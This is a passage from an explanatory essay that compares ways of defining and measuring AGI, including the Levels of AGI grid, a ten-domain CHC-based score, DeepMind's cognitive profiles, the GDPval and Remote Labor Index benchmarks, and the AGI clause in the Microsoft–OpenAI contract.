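They originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and some later papers still do. A general system that reached Level 5 would be a superintelligence.

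A general system reaches a level by meeting the standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI" overall. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of their paper still rated no system as Competent AGI.

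These ratings are rough, and at least one is hard to reconcile with the standard. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But the Expert level compares a system with people who already have the skill, and most people are not illustrators. Morris and colleagues also suspected that DALL-E 2 was only Competent in practice, because ordinary users found it hard to write good prompts.

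Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. But the comparison makes the scheme more demanding than it looks. Someone who translates as well as the median translator probably can't also do accounts as well as the median accountant, so a Competent AGI would already have a wider range of skills than any one person.

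The levels also allow rival definitions to coexist. Some researchers had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything. Morris and colleagues place that view at the Emerging level, Legg's definition at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. This helps people see that they are arguing about different thresholds, but the label "Emerging AGI" leaves it unclear whether such a system is an AGI at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) interprets the framework as meaning that current systems have not reached any level of genuine AGI, even though the grid lists the chatbots of 2023 under "Emerging AGI".

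Another weakness is that the grid has several grades of performance but only two of generality. Suppose one system reaches the Expert standard on 10% of cognitive tasks and another reaches it on 45%. Neither is an Expert AGI, because neither reaches that standard on most tasks, and the grid doesn't show how much broader the second system is. Lassiter and Bent describe an alternative from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposes five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

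Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks a system must be able to do to count as an AGI. They expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at plenty of things. Yet they also hold that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, that rule would disqualify a system for a single failure. They soften it by imagining a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks until the only failures left are too specialised or odd to matter. They did not build this benchmark, so their levels still serve more as terms for describing systems than as a test.

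"Levels of AGI" has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A teacher could keep AI out of a lesson, and a hospital could restrict a very capable system to giving advice.

### A score out of 100

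*A Definition of AGI* sets its standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It specifies these abilities using Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of mental abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have given people large sets of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts. A statistical technique called factor analysis groups tests with related scores under a shared ability. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. Nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly, although some psychologists criticize it.

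The paper adapts this scheme into ten domains worth 10 points each:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling to essays and long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
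| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition is a set of task descriptions with suggested tests. Anyone can grade a system against them, so two graders may arrive at somewhat different totals. The paper advises graders to rephrase questions or use new ones to guard against contamination.

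On-the-spot reasoning shows how the marking works:

- **Deduction (2 points).** The system solves logic puzzles. An accuracy of 86% on a benchmark called LogiQA 2.0, which is about the human level, is enough.
- **Induction (4 points).** The system does Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. Half the points are for puzzles shown as pictures and half for the same kind of puzzle described in words. For each half, a system below the human median gets nothing, one from the 50th percentile up gets 1 point, and one at the 90th percentile or above gets 2.
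- **Theory of mind (2 points).** The system has to keep track of what other people know. In one question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to be aware of the mould.
- **Planning (1 point).** One task is to fit flights, dates and a meeting with a friend into a trip to three cities. The system needs 90% on two benchmarks.
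- **Adaptation (1 point).** In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player learns how to sort cards only from hearing "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. The system must make fewer than 15 errors.

Many of the points depend on thresholds like these, so the scores are coarser than they look. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, but it may still have been able to solve some logic puzzles. A model can improve a lot below a threshold without gaining any points, then gain two from a small improvement that crosses it.

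Full marks would also be beyond most well-educated adults. They require a 90th-percentile score on Raven's matrices, competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, among other things. The paper acknowledges that a 100% score describes someone "highly proficient" in every tested area, which is a higher standard than having a degree. It is hard to know what a typical graduate would score, and Burnell and colleagues cite the paper as one of several efforts that lack robust comparisons with people.

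### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5

The total rose by 30 points between the two models, from 27% to 57%. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and vision and hearing for another 10. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 no credit for either vision or hearing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, so extending the trend in a straight line to 100% assumes progress in domains where there had been none.

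Memory storage is the clearest gap, with both models scoring zero. The tests check whether a system can recall the address a user mentioned that morning or the topic of yesterday's conversation, or keep applying a correction it received last week. Developers often work around this gap by giving a model a very large amount of text to read at once, so that its working memory stands in for long-term storage. Similarly, a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that the long-text approach takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of context.

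In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of 2026 had no official score. Even mastering ARC-AGI-3 might raise a model's score only slightly. The paper relates its induction and adaptation tests to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and GPT-5 missed 3 points on those two tests. If mastering ARC-AGI-3 meant full marks on both, a system otherwise identical to GPT-5 would score 60% instead of 57%. By comparison, being able to remember the previous week would add up to 10 points.

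### The 2026 framework: ten faculties and a profile

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, also divide cognition into ten parts but do not combine them into a single score. They draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on mental testing. Eight of the parts are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, resisting distractions, and switching to another approach when one isn't working. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these building blocks.

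This list divides up the mind quite differently from CHC theory. It includes general knowledge under memory and has no separate faculty for mathematics. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they want testers to measure it throughout. They also leave out creativity because judges rarely agree on what makes creative work good. Instead, they try to cover it through knowledge, problem solving and mental flexibility.

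Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. Some should be easy for people but hard for machines.
2. They give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. They work out where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty, and plot the ten results as a "cognitive profile".

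Suppose a system outperforms 95% of the sample at reasoning, 80% at perception and 20% at learning. Its profile would show all three figures and the uncertainty in each, which can be large because a badly worded prompt may lower a score and answers vary between attempts. Burnell and colleagues think a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many of them. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

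Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, which complicates some of the tests. If a history question is meant to test memory, a system that looks up the answer online has only shown that it can search. They would decide such cases test by test. *A Definition of AGI* turns search tools off for its common-sense questions and treats dependence on them as a sign of weakness. An assistant that keeps good notes in a separate database might therefore do well on memory under the DeepMind protocol but score poorly under *A Definition of AGI*. The DeepMind approach seems better for judging whether the assistant is useful, provided the notes still work after months of use.

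The framework has produced little evidence about actual systems so far. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academics to create private tests. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) mentions a $200,000 hackathon for evaluations connected with the taxonomy, but the hackathon does not appear to have produced a profile of a real model yet.

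### Whether human tests carry over to machines

Human cognitive abilities tend to go together, so psychologists can use a fairly short test to infer a good deal about abilities it doesn't cover. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices, for example, will probably do better than average on other cognitive tests. Factor analysis finds such patterns by comparing people with one another, so its results need not hold for a language model, which might solve the matrices very well but be unable to remember doing so.

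*A Definition of AGI* accepts that reasoning tests, which strongly predict people's performance in other areas, may not do the same for AI systems. It therefore treats a score on the matrices as evidence of abstract reasoning only. It also gives every domain equal weight, to avoid assuming that the abilities most important in people are the most important in machines.

That is a good answer about inference, but a score with equal weights still depends on how one divides abilities into domains. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Merging those three domains into one would leave eight and lower GPT-5's average from 57% to 47%. The weights within domains look even more arbitrary, since drawing circles quickly with a mouse is part of a 1-point test and so is planning a trip across Europe.

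Some evidence also suggests that machine abilities are correlated. The paper cites 2024 research by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that various AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train a model. But this may only mean that bigger training runs improve many abilities at once. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage but full marks in mathematics, which is a good reason not to infer one ability from another.

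Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework measures what a system accomplishes, so the machine needn't work like a brain. They expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to machines, and they acknowledge that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers. Reading is hard to compare because people read with their eyes, while a language model takes in text directly, which could make the task easier for the model. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page. They also admit that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

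Morris and colleagues were more cautious in 2023, warning that psychological tests might not be valid for machines and that researchers should check this first. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, debates about general intelligence in AI have largely ignored the research on human testing, so that research may already contain precedents for some of these checks.

The objection seems strong against using a few human tests as a shortcut, but weaker against using human abilities as a checklist. If a definition requires a machine to match people, it has to cover the things people can do, however the machine works internally. A machine needs far more thorough testing than a person would, because its result on one test does little to predict its results on others.

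### Averages, minimums and the word "general"

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 90% and the minimum is 0%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is also 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. These rules can rank the same systems very differently:

| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
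|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| All ten at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

*A Definition of AGI* adds up a system's points for each ability, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean. It warns that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by a form of amnesia, so it recommends publishing the whole profile beside the total. It also compares the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but that comparison supports using the lowest ability score instead of the mean.

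The choice of rule doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under that paper's definition, because the threshold is 100% and a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every domain. The rule affects claims about how close a system is. Someone who hears "90%" may think that a tenth of the work remains, when the missing domain could be the hardest one or could limit performance in all the others. With a lower threshold, such as 90%, the rule would also affect which systems count as AGI.

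A geometric mean penalises uneven systems without ignoring their strengths, but it is too sensitive to scores near zero. GPT-5's ten scores have an arithmetic mean of 57% but a geometric mean of 0%, because it scored zero for memory storage. If it had earned one of the ten points for memory storage, the arithmetic mean would be 58% and the geometric mean would be 49%. It seems unlikely that such a small improvement in memory would make the model so much more general.

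One problem with using the minimum score is that it can stay the same even when a system improves greatly in nine of the ten domains. It also tends to fall when testers divide abilities more finely, since a system with adequate memory overall may still be very bad at remembering the order of events. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system is good enough in all ten domains, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, there is about a 40% chance that it will fail at least one.

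Even so, a minimum standard in every domain seems closest to what "general" means. The word refers to range, and getting even better at mathematics does not widen a system's range. The standard could be fairly modest, and testers could repeat borderline tests and tolerate some failures within each domain. An arithmetic mean is useful for tracking progress between models, but it shouldn't be the test of whether a system is general.

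A person with severe amnesia arguably still has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which is a reasonable objection to using a strict minimum as a definition of intelligence itself. But the definitions here concern whether a machine can match the range of a healthy adult's cognitive abilities, and someone with severe amnesia would need help with many tasks that most adults manage alone.

Burnell and colleagues avoid an overall average, but they still need one score for each faculty. The simplest method they mention is to combine the results of all the tasks within that faculty. Their memory faculty covers both knowledge of facts and memory for particular events, so a model that knows a great deal of history but cannot remember the previous day could beat the human median on memory. The profile would then not show the model's amnesia. *A Definition of AGI* makes that failure easier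 to see because it treats memory storage as a separate domain. Testers who use the DeepMind framework could solve the problem by publishing the results for the abilities within each faculty.

### Minimal and full AGI

The standard a machine should meet in each domain depends on which people it has to match. Legg distinguishes between minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and full AGI, which can do everything human minds can, including rare achievements such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. His forecast is about minimal AGI.

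The DeepMind profiles are a natural way to test for these, but the match is loose. A typical person does not score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would. A test for minimal AGI should therefore probably set its standard somewhat below the median in each faculty.

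Scoring at the 99th percentile in all ten abilities is a poor test of full AGI, because a sample of 1,000 adults contains about ten people in the top 1% at problem solving but probably no one who has transformed physics. Burnell and colleagues recognise that no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability, and they call for further scrutiny of any system that scores this well. To test for full AGI, testers would have to look directly at the achievements of exceptional people, which are hard to turn into a repeatable test.

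Jagged abilities make the distinction between minimal and full AGI harder to apply. A system could have some of the abilities that full AGI requires while lacking some that minimal AGI requires, even though the names suggest that it would reach one level and then the other. For example, it could prove theorems that the best mathematicians have failed to prove and still forget what its user told it last week. A total score might put it close to either level, depending on how each ability is weighted, while a profile would show what it still couldn't do.

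## Doing most economically valuable work

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence are based directly on what paid work a machine could do, because a profile of mental abilities doesn't show whether a person or a machine could hold down a job.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines did acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, lists this test among the more demanding operational definitions. The test covers physical work as well as office work, and the sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist,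 financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. He also hoped for general systems that could learn a job as people do, instead of a separate program for each one.

One advantage of the employment test is that employers already have to decide whether work is good enough to pay for, and they can do this without a theory of intelligence.

### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

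OpenAI adopted a similar idea in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or setting a threshold.

Small changes to the wording make a big difference to what qualifies. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version is easier to meet because it doesn't require autonomy or physical work, and a machine can qualify by merely equalling people.

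"Highly autonomous" must allow for some checking of the work, since most employees have a manager and senior lawyers read every contract that junior ones handle. The Charter doesn't set a standard for how much supervision is allowed, but a sensible one might be the amount that a competent person in the same job gets.

"Outperform" doesn't specify which people a system is compared with or what kind of performance counts. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but "outperform" could also naturally mean beating the median worker. It is also unclear whether a much lower price can make up for slightly worse work, as in AI Impacts' example of cheap haircuts.

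"Economically valuable work" is broader than cognitive work, so on a plain reading it includes roofing and cleaning. It may also include unpaid work. Parents who look after their own children do work of obvious economic value, but any calculation based on wages omits it.

The plural "systems" matters because a thousand specialised programs might together outperform people at most work, even if each was narrow. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft has almost the same definition in the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The singular seems closer to what most people mean by "general".

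### Counting "most"

Suppose an economy has only three jobs, each made up of ten tasks, and AI beats people at seven tasks in every job. Suppose also that the other three tasks, which might involve calming clients and taking responsibility for mistakes, account for 60% of the wages in each job.

| What one counts | AI's share | Is that "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 21 of 30, or 70% | Yes |
| Jobs in which AI is better at most tasks | 3 of 3, or 100% | Yes |
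| Wages | 40% | No |
| Complete jobs | 0 of 3, or 0% | No |

The answer therefore depends entirely on what one counts.

The task and job counts can also change differently when the AI's overall ability stays the same. If the AI could do all ten tasks in two of the jobs and one task in the third, it would still do 21 of the 30 tasks, but it would now do two of the three jobs completely. If it instead did seven tasks in each job, and an analyst split each of the other three into five smaller ones, every job would have 22 tasks, and the AI's share would fall from 70% to 32% without any change in the work.

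Counting wages avoids the second problem, because splitting a task also splits the pay for it. It also seems to fit "economically valuable" best. But employers pay people for jobs, not individual tasks, so someone has to estimate how much of a nurse's salary is for taking blood and how much is for noticing that a patient looks worse than yesterday. Counting complete jobs fits "highly autonomous" better, since a person has to stay involved until every essential task is automated. The two phrases in the Charter therefore fit different counts, and its wording doesn't settle which to use. The survey term, "high-level machine intelligence", mostly avoids the problem by requiring every task.

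### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selects the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product an expert delivered, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. OpenAI published 220 of them. The median task in that set takes an expert about five hours and is worth about $175 at typical wages.

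To score a model, experts in the occupation compare its work with a human expert's without being told which is which. They could sometimes recognize a model's work by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the benchmark's launch, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the human expert's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models did this in "just over half" of the tasks, which doesn't match that figure. The models date from 2025, so these results are only a starting point for judging what the models of 2026 can do.

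The same paper has a calculation that shows why autonomy matters. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts and 474 times more cheaply, if the customer simply accepts whatever comes out. Suppose instead that an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time, so the expected total is:

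4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the work only 1.12 times faster. The experts would have finished sooner without the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time. The calculation slightly understates the models' usefulness, because reviewers would probably get quicker with practice, and human work needs reviewing too. But it leaves out the harm from bad mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, meaning they would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life.

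GDPval also gives the model much more help than a new employee usually gets, because the prompt contains all the necessary context. The model has one attempt and no colleagues to consult. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. The benchmark excludes physical tasks and anything that depends on talking to people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. It excludes such tasks even within the 44 occupations it covers, since an occupation could qualify as digital with up to 40% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, done away from a computer. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model could do the 44 jobs.

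### The Remote Labor Index: completing freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name (RLI) in the same month, using projects from the freelance market. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The work includes architecture, 3D modelling, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

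The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built the index together. Scale AI says they chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a product to deliver. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some projects are far bigger. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives a total of over 6,000 hours, which implies an average of at least 25 hours per project.

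An AI agent attempts the whole project. Three people then compare the result with a paid professional's work and rate it as failing, meeting or exceeding that standard, with the majority deciding. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that meet or exceed the standard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the standard is work that "a paying client would actually accept". Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but it was easy for them to agree because agents failed nearly every project at launch.

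| Agent | When reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives the launch scores by agent. They correspond to about four, five and six projects out of 240, so the order of those three agents means very little. The later rise to 16.1% is much too big to dismiss in the same way, though the models may not account for all of it. According to the Center's announcement, which Human Progress reprinted, the newer models also had "stronger agent scaffolding", meaning a better harness. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

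### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the RLI projects. A reader who saw only one of these results might think AI was close to doing most digital work or could do almost none, depending on the benchmark.

Part of the explanation is the mix of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models produce fairly easily. The RLI includes a lot of animation, audio and 3D design, where an agent has to operate specialised software and judge how the result looks or sounds. RLI projects are also longer, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won less often on longer tasks even within GDPval.

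The scoring rules probably matter as well. Suppose one grader in three thinks the model's work is at least as good as the person's on every task. The model scores 33% if each grader's opinion counts separately, but 0% if the majority decides each project. GDPval collects up to nine comparisons per task for each model, while the RLI uses the majority rule. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a model could often have won some votes on work that most graders would have rejected.

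Neither score estimates the share of all paid work that AI could do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on both benchmarks, and on a third called APEX-Agents, to go with greater usefulness in practice. But they point out that the benchmark tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. A freelance architect, for example, has to find a client and discover what the client wants before there is a brief to give to an AI agent.

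The RLI seems better than GDPval for judging whether a system meets the Charter's definition, because it tests whole projects and requires an acceptable result. GDPval, however, covers a much better sample of occupations. A test that combined GDPval's range of occupations with projects as long as the RLI's would be more informative than either, but very expensive, since graders already spend over an hour on each GDPval comparison.

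### Suleyman's million dollars and OpenAI's five stages

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Hassabis, proposed a test in 2023 that includes finding customers. An AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would need to spot a product that might sell, have it designed and manufactured, write the listing, and deal with whatever goes wrong. Suleyman allowed people to help with formalities such as opening a bank account. He called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and considered it a milestone on the way to AGI.

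The test measures autonomy well because nobody divides the work into steps. It is worse at separating skill from luck. An AI that put the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at odds of ten to one would have about a 10% chance of reaching $1 million, and a company that ran 20 such agents would probably have at least one success to publicize. Restricting the AI to retail would prevent gambling, but it could still succeed through a lucky guess about which toy will be popular at Christmas. Testers would need to repeat the experiment many times and report the losses. If the method worked, however, thousands of other agents would soon be selling similar products, and later agents might fail only because of competition from earlier successful ones.

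OpenAI has also used a set of stages that Bloomberg reported in July 2024:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which can solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI reportedly told its staff at the time that it was at the first stage and close to the second. The stages describe roles more than amounts of ability, and an AI might not pass through them in order. For example, a system could help with an invention while still being too unreliable to book a complicated trip. The fifth stage comes closest to the Charter's definition, but some organisations are much easier to run than others. An AI that could run a three-person translation agency, but not an airline, might reasonably count as having reached that stage.

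### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

A vague definition of AGI is a bigger problem for companies whose contracts depend on it than for researchers. In 2019, OpenAI promised to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in OpenAI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

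OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used the Charter's definition of AGI but set no threshold for tasks, jobs or wages. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. That worry seems reasonable, because OpenAI had a financial interest in the decision and the wording was loose enough for it to declare AGI well before everyone else agreed.

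In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI's systems would count as AGI only when they could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the agreement added this threshold to the Charter's definition, so a system would have had to satisfy both.

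As Willison quotes it, the condition was that the systems "have the ability to generate" the profits, so the common description of it as defining AGI as $100 billion in profit isn't quite right. It might have been enough to show that OpenAI could make the money before it had done so, though it is unclear how anyone would have shown that. The figure came from the limit on what OpenAI had agreed to pay its early investors, so it looks much more like a way to protect them than a theory about intelligence.

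In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the experts or include a definition for them to use. The panel's decision would also matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

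A joint statement that Microsoft (2026) published in February confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later the companies changed the terms again. The April announcement from Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention AGI at all:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
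| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress the technology makes |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |

Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are probably right, because the main terms now depend on dates and amounts of money. But this is an inference, and the last row of the table leaves some doubt. If the old provision on research methods survives, a verdict from the panel could still end those rights before 2030.

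OpenAI seems to have become less attached to the term AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a new statement of principles from April in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave AGI less prominence than it had in the Charter.

### Profit depends on the market

One objection to a profit threshold is that profit depends on much more than what a system can do. Suppose two companies develop identical systems that can do most office work. If they compete on price, customers may get nearly all the benefit and neither company may earn much. If only one company had such a system, it could charge far more. A profit threshold could therefore count the monopolist's system as AGI but not the two competitors' systems, even though all three can do the same things.

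The opposite error, in which a company reaches $100 billion with products well short of AGI, is a realistic possibility because the reported threshold was a total, not an annual figure.

Slow adoption can also delay the profits. Patwardhan and colleagues treat adoption and GDP growth as lagging indicators, because earlier technologies such as electricity and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy. When The Information's report appeared in 2024, OpenAI was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029, according to The Decoder. A capable system could therefore have existed for several years before OpenAI reported a profit.

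Defining the threshold by the profit a system could make, as the contract reportedly did, would help only a little. Someone would have to predict prices, competitors, regulation and running costs, and economists disagree about those roughly as much as AI researchers disagree about intelligence.

Spending on AI can still be useful evidence. Paying customers care about reliability and about the awkward parts of a job that a benchmark leaves out, and they usually stop paying if the work is bad. If businesses in many industries kept paying for AI systems to do whole jobs without supervision, that would be better evidence for the Charter's kind of AGI than a high GDPval score. But the evidence would depend on what the businesses were buying, which a single profit figure would not show.

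### Automated work gets cheaper

A different objection applies even to tests that ignore profit. Once machines can do a task cheaply, its price usually falls, so a measure based on current prices gives it less weight. In the economy with three jobs, AI beats people at tasks that earn 40% of wages. If employers start using it and the price of those tasks drops by 90%, while the amount of work stays the same, then for every $100 they used to spend, they now spend $4 on the automated tasks and $60 on the others. AI's share of the value falls from 40% to about 6%, although the system is as capable as before.

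If this happened again with each new ability, AI might never do "most" of the valuable work. People would keep moving to tasks that machines couldn't yet do, and most spending would go to those tasks.

The automated work's share of spending can also rise, because people may buy much more of it when it is cheaper. If employers in the example bought 20 times as much of it at the lower price, they would spend $80 on it, or 57% of the new total. The AI would then do "most" of the valuable work without having learned to do anything new. The objection is that the share measured at current prices can go up or down for reasons unrelated to ability.

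Continued human employment similarly wouldn't prove that a system had failed the Charter's test, because a company can have good reason to keep a worker whom a machine outperforms. In issue 464 of his newsletter *Import AI*, the Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) presents the RLI's rise to 16.1% as a contest between AI capability and human comparative advantage. Comparative advantage means that it can make sense to leave work to someone who is worse at it, if the better worker has something more valuable to do. Suppose an hour of scarce computing time produces $500 worth of drug research or $50 worth of bookkeeping, and a human bookkeeper produces $30 worth in an hour. The company should use the machine for research and keep the bookkeeper, even though the machine is better at bookkeeping.

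One solution is to fix the list of work and the weights in advance, using the jobs and wages of a particular year. The year has to be fairly recent. Most American workers in 1800 were farmers, and modern machinery could do most of their work. Under a list from that year, a large collection of tractors and harvesters would nearly qualify as AGI, falling short mainly because the machines need drivers and mechanics.

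Even a recent list would go out of date as new jobs appeared and old ones vanished. Updating the list every year would make the standard change again, but testers could keep the original list for the main score and separately test the system on jobs that didn't exist when its developers built it. The separate test would also check whether the system could learn the work, as Nilsson originally wanted.

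## What passing a single test shows

People often base claims about AGI on one striking result, such as a computer winning at chess or proving a famous theorem, instead of a full profile of abilities or a large sample of jobs. Such a result is evidence of AGI only if an AGI would be more likely to achieve it than a system that isn't one. That difference is hard to estimate, and researchers have been badly wrong about it before. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposals, from the Turing test to a robot that makes coffee, and says that none is generally accepted as an empirical test.

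### Problems that seemed to need general intelligence

Researchers call a problem AI-complete if they think only a machine with general intelligence could solve it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems. Computer scientists have proved that each NP-complete problem can be converted into every other, so a fast method for one would provide fast methods for all of them. Nobody has comparable proofs for AI-complete problems, so calling a problem AI-complete only expresses a belief about what solving it requires.

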